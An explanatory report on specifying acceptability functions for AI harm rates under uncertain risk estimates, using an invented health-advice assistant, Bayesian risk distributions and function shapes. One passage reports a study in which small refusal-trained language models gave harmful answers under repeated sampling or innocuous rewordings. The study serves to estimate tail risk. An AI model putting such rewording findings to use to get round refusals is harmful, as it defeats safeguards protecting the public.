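# How to specify acceptability functions for AI harms when the risk estimates are uncertain

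## What an acceptability function is and what it decides

Organisations that build, buy or regulate AI systems have to decide whether to release a system, restrict its use, delay it or choose a different one. They have to decide without knowing how often the system will harm people once the public is using it, because tests give only an estimate, which may be wrong. An acceptability function is a rule that gives each level of harm the system might cause a score for how acceptable that level would be. It lets a decision-maker take account of every harm rate consistent with the evidence, rather than comparing one best estimate with one limit.

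### Harm, risk and uncertainty

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an analysis of a draft of the European Union's AI law, takes harm to mean "any adverse effect on health, safety and fundamental rights". For example, an AI assistant that answers health questions causes harm if it tells a user to double a dose of heart medicine and the user ends up in hospital. Severity is how bad the harm is, so a night under observation is less severe than a death.

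In the same analysis, the probability of harm depends on how often people encounter a hazard, how often something goes wrong when they do, and the chance of preventing or reducing the damage. For the health assistant, these would be how often users ask about doses, how often the answer is dangerously wrong, and how often a pharmacist or the user notices in time. A laboratory error rate measures only how often answers are wrong, so it is not enough to estimate how often people are harmed.

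The final text of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains much the same definition. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that different readings of "combination" can lead to different outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the obvious reading, multiplication, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same thing. For example, a thousand users who each lose a day to nausea could get the same risk score as one user who dies. They preferred to record a risk as a list of what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

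A harm rate measures how often one harm from such a list, specified beforehand, occurs, for instance as serious harms per 10,000 conversations. Because specifying the harm fixes its severity, a single number, r, can describe the risk. Even when r is known, the number of harms is subject to chance variation, which no amount of research removes. If the assistant caused serious harm in exactly 1 conversation in 10,000, independently each time, the next 10,000 conversations would still contain no serious harm about 37% of the time, and three or more serious harms about 8% of the time.

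Uncertainty about the rate is a lack of knowledge, and research reduces it. Before release, an assessor may be unable to tell whether the assistant's true rate is 0.5 or 2 per 10,000, and further testing would narrow that range. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between stochastic and epistemic uncertainty in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, and they found that AI evaluators often leave uncertainty out. Of 21 metrics commonly used to judge the fairness of hiring tools, only one could quantify uncertainty, and 75% of the time the results came without any estimate of variability.

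A risk distribution expresses uncertainty about the harm rate by assigning probabilities to its possible values. An assessor might put a 70% chance on the assistant's rate being below 1 per 10,000, 25% on its being between 1 and 3 per 10,000, and 5% on anything higher. This approach goes back at least to Kaplan and Garrick, who used "frequency" for what a very long run of trials would show and "probability" for a person's degree of confidence. With that distinction, one can draw a probability curve over an unknown frequency. For a coin, the curve over the long-run share of heads gives the probability of heads on the next toss, but that single probability isn't enough to recover the curve. Reducing a risk distribution to a best estimate of the harm rate loses information in the same way.

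### The function, with a threshold as its simplest case

An acceptability function a(r) scores each harm rate r from 0 (wholly unacceptable) to 1 (fully acceptable). If r is measured in serious harms per 10,000 conversations, a hospital considering the health assistant might set a(0.1) at 1, a(1) at 0.6 and a(5) at 0. These scores do not depend on how any particular model performed, so the hospital could set them before seeing any test results. There is a good case for doing so, because the hospital's preference for a particular model is then less likely to influence the standard.

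A threshold is a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk, such as "no more than 1 serious harm per 10,000 conversations". It is an acceptability function too, the one that drops from 1 to 0 at the limit L:

a(r) = 1 if r ≤ L, and a(r) = 0 if r > L.

With the limit L set at 1 per 10,000, a rate of 0.99 per 10,000 scores 1 and a rate of 1.01 scores 0, although hardly anyone could tell the two apart in practice. A rate of 50 also scores 0, the same as 1.01. Anyone who treats the limit as a full account of what is acceptable has accepted both judgements, which are hard to defend as a description of what people care about. However, a sharp line is easy to state and audit, and that may be reason enough to keep one. Other functions fall gradually as the rate rises.

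Thresholds can also look more scientific than they are. Wilson and colleagues discuss a disparate impact rule for employment, under which hiring is unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The figure comes from legal precedent and tradition, and they know of no evidence that 80% marks unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. They classify this as epistemic uncertainty, which seems only partly right. Studies could show how a 70% threshold affects applicants, but someone would still have to decide how large an effect is unacceptable.

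Their illustration of the same rule also shows that the average alone doesn't determine the probability of an unfair result. When the expected ratio was 0.85, on the fair side of the threshold, widening the spread of possible outcomes raised that probability by over 60% without changing the average. When the expected ratio was 0.75, on the unfair side, a wider spread lowered the probability.

### Belief, value and decision

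The claim "this assistant is safe enough to release" combines three judgements that need different kinds of support. The first is a belief about how large the risk is, informed by test records and incident reports and expressed as a risk distribution. The second is a value judgement about how acceptable each level of harm would be, expressed as the function a(r). The third is what to do, which a decision rule determines from the distribution and the function. One common rule is to average a(r) over the risk distribution and choose the system with the higher average.

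Separating the risk estimate from the judgment of what risk is acceptable helps most when people disagree. Suppose two members of a review board vote against the health assistant. One thinks the tests missed harms and the true rate is near 3 per 10,000. The other accepts the estimate of 0.7 per 10,000 but thinks that is too many. Another month of testing might change the first member's vote, but it wouldn't change the vote of the second, who needs an argument about what the assistant is worth to its users.

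Existing definitions of safety contain part of this division. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, and explains risk, acceptability and confidence separately. Habli calls acceptability a social notion rather than a technical one, which raises the questions of who finds the risk acceptable and "given what else". NIST gives guidance on assessing risk but does not prescribe risk tolerance, the readiness to bear a risk to achieve one's objectives. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes acceptability judgements as value-laden and dependent on context. Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered a requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" unworkable, especially if read narrowly, and found draft amendments that introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit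 analysis more promising.

A limit also needs a decision rule that specifies how to compare an uncertain risk estimate with it. People overlook this rule more easily because the limit seems sufficient by itself. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets developers check either whether the mean estimate lies below the threshold or whether the upper end of the confidence interval does. Suppose the limit is 2 harms per 10,000, the mean estimate is 1.5 and the interval reaches up to 2.4. The system passes the first check and fails the second. A point-estimate threshold, which accepts a system if a single best estimate lies below the limit, therefore combines a value judgement with a decision rule, and each needs its own justification.

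Belief and value are not as separate as this suggests. Habli treats risk as a social construct rather than an objective truth that someone could calculate. Kaplan and Garrick agree that risk is relative to the observer. In their example, a man in Los Angeles did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox, so to him reaching in was no risk at all. Yet they also hold that two rational people with identical evidence must assess a risk identically. This is closer to Habli's position than it looks, because it assumes that both people are assessing the same list of scenarios with the same measure of damage, and choosing what goes on the list is partly a choice about what matters. A board that counts hospital admissions and ignores needless panic has made a value judgement before anyone estimates the risk. Values therefore enter both in the statement of the harm and in a(r), and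 belief is separate from value only after the board has decided what to count.

Kaplan and Garrick raise a deeper objection to any free-standing scale of acceptable harm: "Considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable!" People take risks for the benefits that come with them, and a risk they would otherwise accept becomes unacceptable if they can get the same benefit more safely or reduce the risk at small cost. On this view, the acceptable risk is the one that belongs to the best available option. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, similarly argued against judging risks apart from a technology's benefits or without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed.

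An acceptability function can still be defined, but only for a stated use with stated benefits and alternatives. The acceptability score for 1 serious harm per 10,000 conversations could reasonably be higher for people who live three hours from a clinic than for patients on a staffed ward. The score should fall if an equally useful assistant with half the harm rate comes onto the market.

Kaplan and Garrick also doubted whether a risk should be reduced to a single number at all. They showed how to do it, by assigning a utility to each level of damage and taking the average, but warned that averaging discards a great deal of information. They wondered whether it might be better to compare two designs directly and ask whether the safer one is worth the extra money. That may well be better for one person making a single choice between two designs. It works less well for an organisation that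 reviews many models a year and has to show that it treated them alike, because a direct comparison doesn't set a standard for the next case. The sensible course is to show the risk distribution alongside any score calculated from it.

### The status of the term

"Acceptability function" is not a standard term in AI risk management and has no recognised founding paper. In research on language models, "acceptability" usually means how natural a sentence sounds to a native speaker. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews experiments in which speakers' ratings of sentences fell along a gradient. Both uses of the word involve a graded score, but the sentence ratings are unrelated to tolerance of harm.

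Older fields have functions that are more similar to an acceptability function. A utility function in decision theory scores outcomes by how much a person prefers them, and a loss function in statistics scores them by how bad they are. A good choice has high expected utility or low expected loss. Both functions can cover benefits as well as harms, whereas a(r) covers only harm, with the benefits taken as given.

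Engineers have worked with risk criteria for decades. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) is a critical guide to the subject, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The British criteria, set out in the UK Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, have an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable region, and a region between them where a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. These criteria amount to an acceptability function with three levels and a condition attached to the middle one.

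The counterpart in mathematical finance is the acceptance set, the collection of financial positions that a supervisor would allow. It belongs to a theory of risk measures that began with *Coherent Measures of Risk* by Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999). Föllmer and Weber (2015) explain in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* that the risk of a position is the amount of money its holder must add to bring it into the set. An acceptance set sorts whole uncertain prospects into acceptable and unacceptable, while an acceptability function scores single levels of harm. Föllmer and Weber also treat a case that combines the two approaches, in which a supervisor scores each possible outcome by its utility, averages the scores to get the expected utility, and accepts every position whose average reaches some minimum.

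### Two models and one limit

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A company has built two versions of an AI health-advice assistant and wants to release one. Its safety board has proposed a limit of 1 serious harm per 10,000 conversations, and each version has been through a round of test conversations.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test conversations | 200,000 | 50,000 |
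| Serious harms | 15 | 3 |
| Serious harms per 10,000 conversations | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Proposed limit per 10,000 conversations | 1 | 1 |

Both estimates are below the limit, so both models pass a point-estimate threshold. B has the lower estimate but may not be the safer model.

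## Stating the harm and the uncertain estimate of it

An acceptability function takes a harm rate as its input, so whoever specifies the function has to define which harms count toward the rate. The safety board's proposed limit of 1 serious harm per 10,000 conversations leaves much of this undefined. Two board members could both support the limit even if one counts any hospital visit as a serious harm and the other counts only deaths and permanent injuries.

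### Choosing what to count

The board first has to choose which harmful event to count. Dangerous answers are easy to count, but many of them hurt no one. Hospital admissions and deaths caused by acting on an answer are closer to what people care about, but counting them requires following up users and judging what caused each admission or death. In the example, a serious harm is an admission or death of this kind, and the company is assumed to have followed up its test users to get the figures.

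The unit changes how large the same risk looks. Suppose the rate is 1 serious harm per 10,000 conversations and the average user has 50 conversations a year. Each year, about 1 user in 200 then suffers a serious harm, and a service with a million users causes about 5,000. A rate per conversation also makes a design look five times safer if it splits each consultation into five short conversations, even though it causes the same number of harms. A yearly total avoids that problem, but it can make a popular and fairly safe assistant look worse than a dangerous one that hardly anyone uses. Any of these units can hide small harms spread over many people. The example keeps the rate per conversation, which the board can convert to the other units if it knows how much people use the service.

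Exposure is how often people meet the situation in which the harm can happen. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, separates all the activity at risk from the decisions that the system influenced, those that a failure affected and those that ended in harm. The distinction matters when testing and real use differ. If only conversations about medication can lead to serious harm and they make up 20% of the test, a rate of 1 serious harm per 10,000 conversations means 5 per 10,000 medication conversations. In a hospital where 60% of conversations are about medication, the same assistant would cause 3 serious harms per 10,000 conversations. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) adjusted published test results in this way and found that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in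 implied real-world risk.

The board needs a severity scale if it wants to treat a night under observation differently from a death. Grading harms from 1 to 5 and averaging the grades assumes that the step from a night's observation to a lasting injury is as large as the step from a lasting injury to death. Srivastava advises against turning such grades into numbers and suggests estimating the probability of harm at or above a stated level. For the health assistant, that would mean one rate for serious harms and another for deaths, each with its own acceptability function.

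Finally, the board has to choose between absolute risk, which is all the harm that results from using the system, and marginal risk, which is the harm the system adds to a stated baseline. Suppose the baseline is searching the web, which leads to 0.5 serious harms per 10,000 similar questions. An assistant with a rate of 0.8 then has a marginal risk of 0.3. If the rate for web searching were 1.2, the same assistant would have a marginal risk of −0.4, meaning that it prevents harm overall.

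Marginal risk is a better guide than absolute risk to whether a release will leave people safer. However, it requires a second estimate, of the baseline risk, which is often worse than the first, and the difference carries the uncertainty of both. It also depends on which baseline the board chooses. If the board compares each new assistant with those already on the market and lets each one add a little risk, the total can rise substantially without any single release looking bad. The board has to set a(r) for the same kind of risk it estimates, because an absolute rate of 0.3 and a marginal rate of 0.3 are different amounts of harm.

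### Splitting the rate into failure, harm and severity

Laboratory tests usually count failures, such as dangerous answers, and someone then has to estimate how much harm would follow. Srivastava uses an identity for this, taken from earlier work with a co-author:

expected harm per conversation = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | F, H]

Here F is a failure of a stated kind, H is harm from that failure after any safeguards have acted, and S is the severity of the harm in a measurable unit. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous dose in 20 of 10,000 conversations, 5% of those answers put someone in hospital, and the average stay is four days. The harm rate is then 20 × 0.05 = 1 per 10,000 conversations, and the expected harm is 4 hospital days per 10,000 conversations. In the running example, the definition of the event fixes the severity, so r includes only the first two factors.

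Evidence for one factor is little help in estimating the others. Estimating P(F) requires tests on the questions that real users will ask. Estimating P(H | F) requires what Srivastava calls challenge tests, which start from a failure and record how often a pharmacist, a warning screen or the user stops it. Estimating severity requires evidence about consequences, such as hospital records of medication errors. A company that has only run a question-and-answer test has some evidence about P(F) but is guessing P(H | F) and severity.

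Such a calculation can easily overrate safeguards. If a pharmacist misses 10% of dangerous doses and the user misses 20%, multiplying gives a 2% chance that both miss one. That holds only if their mistakes are independent, and a confident, well-written wrong answer may well fool both. Without evidence of independence, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. Small tests can also make a safeguard look more effective than the data support. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it, so the safeguard seems to cut the rate of harm to about 4% of its former level. A cautious comparison, between the highest plausible rate with the safeguard and the lowest plausible rate without it, supports a cut to only 41% of that level.

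The identity is true by definition, but Srivastava says that no one has yet validated the wider method. The formula's main weakness is that it omits some harms. It omits those that occur without a failure, when an assistant behaves exactly as intended and still hurts someone. For example, an accurate list of rare side effects might frighten a patient into stopping heart medicine. It also omits misuse, such as a person asking how much of a drug would kill a relative. Srivastava gives misuse a separate formula, which multiplies the probability of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds and the severity of the resulting harm. The probability of an attempt is especially hard to estimate because people change what they try as they learn what works.

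### From test counts to risk distributions

The example's test results are counts of harms, and Bayes' theorem turns a count into a risk distribution. Let n be the number of test conversations in units of 10,000, so n is 20 for model A and 5 for model B. If each conversation carries the same small and independent chance of serious harm, the number of harms k follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k harms | r) = (nr)^k e^(−nr) / k!

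The theorem multiplies this by a prior, which expresses what the assessor believed about r before the test. A flat prior gives every value of r the same weight, so the product is proportional to r^k e^(−nr). This is the form of a Gamma distribution with shape k + 1 and rate n, which has mean (k + 1)/n and variance (k + 1)/n².

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harms observed per 10,000 conversations | 0.75 | 0.60 |
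| Risk distribution for r | Gamma(16, 20) | Gamma(4, 5) |
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Range with 95% probability | 0.46 to 1.24 | 0.22 to 1.75 |

B's apparent advantage has gone. The observed rates, 0.75 for A and 0.60 for B, are still the most probable single values, but each distribution has a longer tail on the high side, which pulls the mean above the peak. A flat prior has the same effect on the mean as adding one harm to the count. One more harm in 200,000 conversations raises A's rate by 0.05, while one more in 50,000 raises B's by 0.2. B's mean shifts more because three harms in a short test are compatible with a true rate well above 0.6.

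The exact tie between the means depends on the prior. A common alternative gives r a weight proportional to 1/√r, which favours low rates, and the means become about 0.78 for A and 0.70 for B. The choice of prior has much less effect on the difference in spread, since B's variance remains between three and four times A's. An assessor who knows how similar assistants have performed should use that knowledge instead of either formula.

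Both distributions also assume that the test conversations resemble real ones, that the follow-up found every serious harm and that the harms were independent. If A's 15 harms all came from three wrong entries in a drug database, the test provides much less information than 15 independent harms would, so the range should be wider than the one in the table.

### Tests with no failures, and very rare failures

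A test that finds no harm puts an upper bound on the rate of harm but does not show that the rate is zero. If each trial has probability p of harm, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n for large n (the rule of three). By Srivastava's figures, 29 trials without harm put the rate below 1 in 10 with 95% confidence, 299 put it below 1 in 100, and 2,995 put it below 1 in 1,000.

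Bringing the upper bound below the board's limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without serious harm. If B had caused no serious harm in its 50,000 conversations, the upper bound would have been 0.6 per 10,000, and the flat prior gives the same figure. This bound doesn't show where below 0.6 the rate lies. A board can also choose a level other than 95%, based on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one.

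Statistical certification turns such a bound into a formal test. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority should first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The paper treats this as a value judgement, like setting a speed limit. A tester then takes an input, makes many small random changes to it and records how much confidence the system gives to its leading wrong answer each time. If those scores are normally distributed, or a standard transformation can make them so, the tester can calculate how often the wrong answer would win. The tester repeats this over many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The tester does not need access to the inside of the model.

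Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1% of the true probability on networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough to check exactly. On language models tested with random typing errors, the scores often failed the test for normality, so the formal guarantee did not apply. The estimates were still close, for instance 94.44% against a true 94.61%, but that error of 0.17 percentage points, or 17 per 10,000, is much larger than a limit of 1 per 10,000.

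The main example is a car's emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. It is meant as a proof of concept, not as the certification of a real car. The margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about how the scores vary, so shrinking it to one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2 × 10^18 sampled images, even if the system never failed. The approach looks more practical for limits around 1 in 100.

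Researchers can find rare failures with less computation if they have the model's weights. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that checking one answer per request misses many failures. They put 313 harmful requests to five small language models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer.

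To avoid sampling on that scale, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from that version, and corrected for the difference:

estimated probability of harm = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

For each sampled answer x, h(x) is 1 if a judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model would give it, and q(x) is the probability that the sampling model would. If the sampling model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as one thousandth of a harm. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

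Angell and colleagues also found that innocent-looking changes of wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. An estimate for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to how often users will get harmful answers. Estimates over many phrasings did better. From 30% of the rephrased requests, the researchers could predict fairly accurately how bad the worst request in the other 70% would be.

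A health company could use this method to estimate P(F), the probability that its own model gives a harmful answer to a given question. It would still need to know how often users ask such questions and what happens after they get the answer. The experiments covered small models and single questions, and an automated judge classified the answers as harmful or not, so its errors directly affect the estimate.

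### What published evaluations leave out

Many buyers of AI systems will have no test data of their own and will rely on published results, which seldom contain enough information to build a risk distribution. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Of these, 166 (79%) relied solely or mainly on the proportion of answers that passed or failed, typically given as a single figure with no confidence interval. Uncertainty was mentioned in 198 of the 210, but usually as a disclaimer that can't be used in a calculation.

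Leaving out the number of questions can hide a large difference in uncertainty. A 2% failure rate could come from 2 failures in 100 questions or 200 in 10,000. With a flat prior, the 95% range is roughly 0.6% to 7% in the first case and 1.7% to 2.3% in the second.

Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Most benchmarks (68%) also tested single exchanges, although a user asking about symptoms may go back and forth many times. Yu and colleagues recommend calling these results observed frequencies instead of probabilities and adding a safety margin, as engineers do, before applying them to real use. They regard the benchmark failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use. This assumption is a sensible precaution, but it isn't always true, because a benchmark full of hostile prompts could easily produce more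 failures than ordinary users would see.

Nearly all the hiring-fairness metrics that Wilson and colleagues reviewed also leave out uncertainty. They measure the size of a disparity but not its probability, so an employer learns the average gap between groups but not how often a hiring round will be unfair. Only four of 28 sets of results included a measure of variation for every result, and none of the studies they checked quantified what the researchers did not know. Hiring is only one field, but it is heavily studied, so practice elsewhere may well be no better.

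### Harms without failure data

Some harms will never appear in a test because they depend on events that haven't happened yet. Suppose an update to the health assistant corrupts its dosing advice for children and nobody notices for a day. None of A's 200,000 test conversations took place after such an update, so Gamma(16, 20) contains no information about this harm.

Probabilistic risk assessment deals with such cases by dividing a scenario into steps and estimating each one. Nuclear engineers, for example, use it to work out which sequences of events could damage a reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) adapts the method for general-purpose AI. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to find hazards, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate.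 Because past data are scarce, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, instead of exact figures.

For the faulty update, assessors might estimate a 1% to 10% yearly chance of such a fault, a 1% to 10% chance that monitoring misses it for a day, and 10 to 100 serious harms if it does. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.001 expected harms a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 1. The range spans a factor of a thousand because each of the three estimates spans a factor of ten. A board can't decide much with that range alone, but it can see that better monitoring would lower both ends.

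Wisakanto and colleagues point out that part of the engineering method doesn't carry over to AI. An engineer can calculate a power grid's failure rate from the known failure rates of its transformers and breakers, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and retraining changes its behaviour. The scenario list therefore depends heavily on the imagination of whoever writes it, and a scenario nobody thought of in effect gets a probability of zero.

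Expert panels are another source of estimates. The largest recent example is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 types of risk, each rated by between 34 and 163 experts. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

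A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical and cost-effective precautions, both fell to about 12%. Even then, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 were at 5% or more.

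Spreading points over levels is useful because it yields a distribution and not just a best guess. But Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that specialists in a field tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The 95% interval around the 21.5% average, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth. The experts also differed sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophe, which an average can conceal.

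The severity scale also caused problems. The "severe" level ended at $10 billion and the "catastrophic" level began at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fit neither level. Either a $100 billion loss or a million deaths counted as catastrophic, although the loss is far easier to imagine, so two experts could give the same probability while thinking of very different events.

For someone specifying an acceptability function, the main limitation is that the panel estimated harm from AI across the world over five years, and no one can derive a single health assistant's contribution from that. The panel's design is easier to reuse than its results. The company could ask a dozen pharmacists and doctors to spread 100 points over possible rates of serious harm, give their reasons, and answer again in a second round. It could then use the answers as a prior and update it with the test data.

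### When a single distribution claims too much

Gamma(4, 5) looks precise, so a reader could easily forget how much of it rests on assumptions. A strength-of-knowledge rating attached to the distribution can remind them. Wilson and colleagues recommend rating the evidence as strong, moderate or weak, based on factors such as the data, methods and key assumptions. Even a careful assessment of a new hazard may deserve a "weak" rating, because the rating describes what is known rather than how well the assessors worked. If the company tested model A only on healthy adults, its estimate might be rated strong for that group and weak for elderly patients on several medicines, even though the distribution is the same.

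Interval probabilities replace a single probability with a range. An assessor might put the chance of an event between 25% and 50% because the evidence doesn't support a more exact estimate. This means the assessor judges the event to be at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as heads in one toss.

In a worked example, Wilson and colleagues estimated how often a language model ranked job applicants' CVs unfairly. Under the 80% rule for disparate impact, 55.4% of the rankings were unfair. Under a cut-off of about 67%, drawn from a test of statistical significance, only 20.7% were. The sampling error was about plus or minus one percentage point for each estimate, so collecting more rankings would hardly have narrowed the gap between them. Wilson and colleagues suggested reporting the chance of harm as between 19.67% and 56.70%.

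That range mixes beliefs about the risk with a value judgment, because nearly all of its width comes from the choice of cut-off. A board that first settled on a definition would have a narrow estimate, whichever cut-off it chose. Interval probabilities are more useful when the definition is fixed but facts are missing.

For example, suppose the board suspects that the health assistant's real users ask harder questions than the test users did, and that this could multiply the harm rate by anything from 1 to 3. It has no basis for saying which multiplier is more likely. A's mean rate then lies between 0.8 and 2.4 per 10,000 conversations, and the board can score the model at both ends of that range. If the decision is the same at both ends, the board doesn't need to know the multiplier. Otherwise, the multiplier is what it most needs to investigate before release.

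## Choosing the shape of the function

The safety board has a defined harm and a risk distribution for each model, but it still has to decide how quickly acceptability should fall as the harm rate rises. This choice also determines how the board treats uncertainty, because some shapes lower the score of a poorly tested model and others raise it.

### Five shapes

In the table, r is the number of serious harms per 10,000 conversations. The linear and concave functions stay at 0 above r = 2.

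| Shape | a(r) | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 if r ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp | 1 up to 0.5, then 1.5 − r, then 0 from 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | 1 − r/2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Concave | 1 − r²/4 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Convex | e^(−r) | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

A step function suits cases where something actually changes at the limit, for example because the law forbids release above it. Otherwise, its main advantage is that it is easy to audit.

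A ramp has a lower limit L₁ and an upper limit L₂, and between them acceptability is a(r) = (L₂ − r)/(L₂ − L₁). It is useful when board members agree that a risk of 0.5 is acceptable and 1.5 is not, but can't agree on an exact limit between the two.

The linear function lowers the score by the same amount for every additional harm, while the concave function lowers it more for later harms than for earlier ones. With the concave function, going from 0 to 0.5 lowers the score by 0.06, and going from 1.5 to 2 lowers it by 0.44.

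The convex function, e^(−r), does the opposite. If harms are independent, it equals the probability that 10,000 conversations will include no serious harm. A board might choose it if a single serious harm would end the programme. It is hard to defend as a view about patients, since the second injury would count for less than the first.

### Curvature and uncertainty

Jensen's inequality connects the shape of a function to its treatment of uncertainty. For a concave function, the average score over a range of possible rates is never higher than the score of the average rate:

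E[a(r)] ≤ a(E[r])

For a convex function the inequality runs the other way, and for a straight line the two sides are equal.

Suppose one assistant has a known rate of 1, and another is equally likely to have a rate of 0.5 or 1.5. The linear function gives both assistants an expected acceptability of 0.5. The concave function gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.69, because acceptability falls more if the rate turns out to be 1.5 than it rises if the rate turns out to be 0.5. The convex function gives the first 0.37 and the second 0.41, so a company gets a higher score for knowing less about its product. With the concave function 1 − r²/4, the penalty for uncertainty is exactly a quarter of the variance, as long as the rate is certain to be below 2.

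Steps and ramps can penalize or reward uncertainty, depending on where the estimate lies. Under the ramp in the table, a known rate of 0.5 scores 1, while an even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.75. At the upper limit, a known rate of 1.5 scores 0, while an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.25. A board that picks a ramp because it seems neutral will therefore reward uncertainty about models near the upper limit.

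### When a straight line is right

A linear function is right when the harms are separate and each one adds the same amount of badness. For the service with a million users, a known rate of 1 means 5,000 serious harms a year. An even chance of a rate of 0.5 or 1.5 means an even chance of 2,500 or 7,500 harms, which also averages 5,000. If the 7,000th injury is no worse than the 70th, the board has no reason to prefer either assistant.

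If the board chooses the concave function anyway, it treats the uncertain assistant as equal to one with a known rate of about 1.12, which would cause about 5,590 serious harms a year. The board would therefore accept almost 600 more serious harms a year, on average, to avoid uncertainty about the rate.

Welfare economics offers some support for adding harms up. *Assessing risky social situations* describes the utilitarian approach, in which the sum of people's expected utilities always equals the expected value of the sum. A theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955 derives this kind of criterion from two requirements: society should judge risks by expected utility, and its judgement should rest on the expected utilities of individuals. *Assessing risky social situations* also notes that the field has not reached a consensus, and one dispute is over inequality between the people affected.

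Thoma (2024), in *Cost‐Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, objects that averaging health outcomes treats patients as risk neutral when they may not be. One patient might prefer four days in hospital for certain to an even chance of none or eight. This is a good objection to averaging over a severity scale, but it has less force against a linear a(r), because the board has already fixed the severity of the harm. A patient who either suffers that harm or doesn't will normally want the chance of it to be as low as possible.

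The linear function in the table is linear only up to r = 2. Above that it is flat, so a rate of 20 scores the same as a rate of 2. The bend at 2 rewards uncertainty, as the ramp's upper limit does. A board that wants a straight line should let the score fall below zero or move the endpoint beyond any plausible rate.

### Reasons for curvature

Irreversibility, a popular reason for extra caution, justifies giving each death a large weight. A straight line can do that, since the first death is as irreversible as the hundredth. The shape depends more on whether the board can reverse its own decision. If it can detect a rate of 5 and withdraw the assistant after a month, the year's harm is the same as that of a full year at a rate of about 0.4. High rates then matter less than they seem to, which is an argument for some convexity. If the company has published the model's weights for anyone to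 download, it can't withdraw the model, and that argument no longer applies.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes the UK Health and Safety Executive's policy of requiring stricter measures as uncertainty grows, depending partly on whether the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. This policy makes most sense where damage leads to further damage, for instance if patients lose trust in medical advice and stop seeking help.

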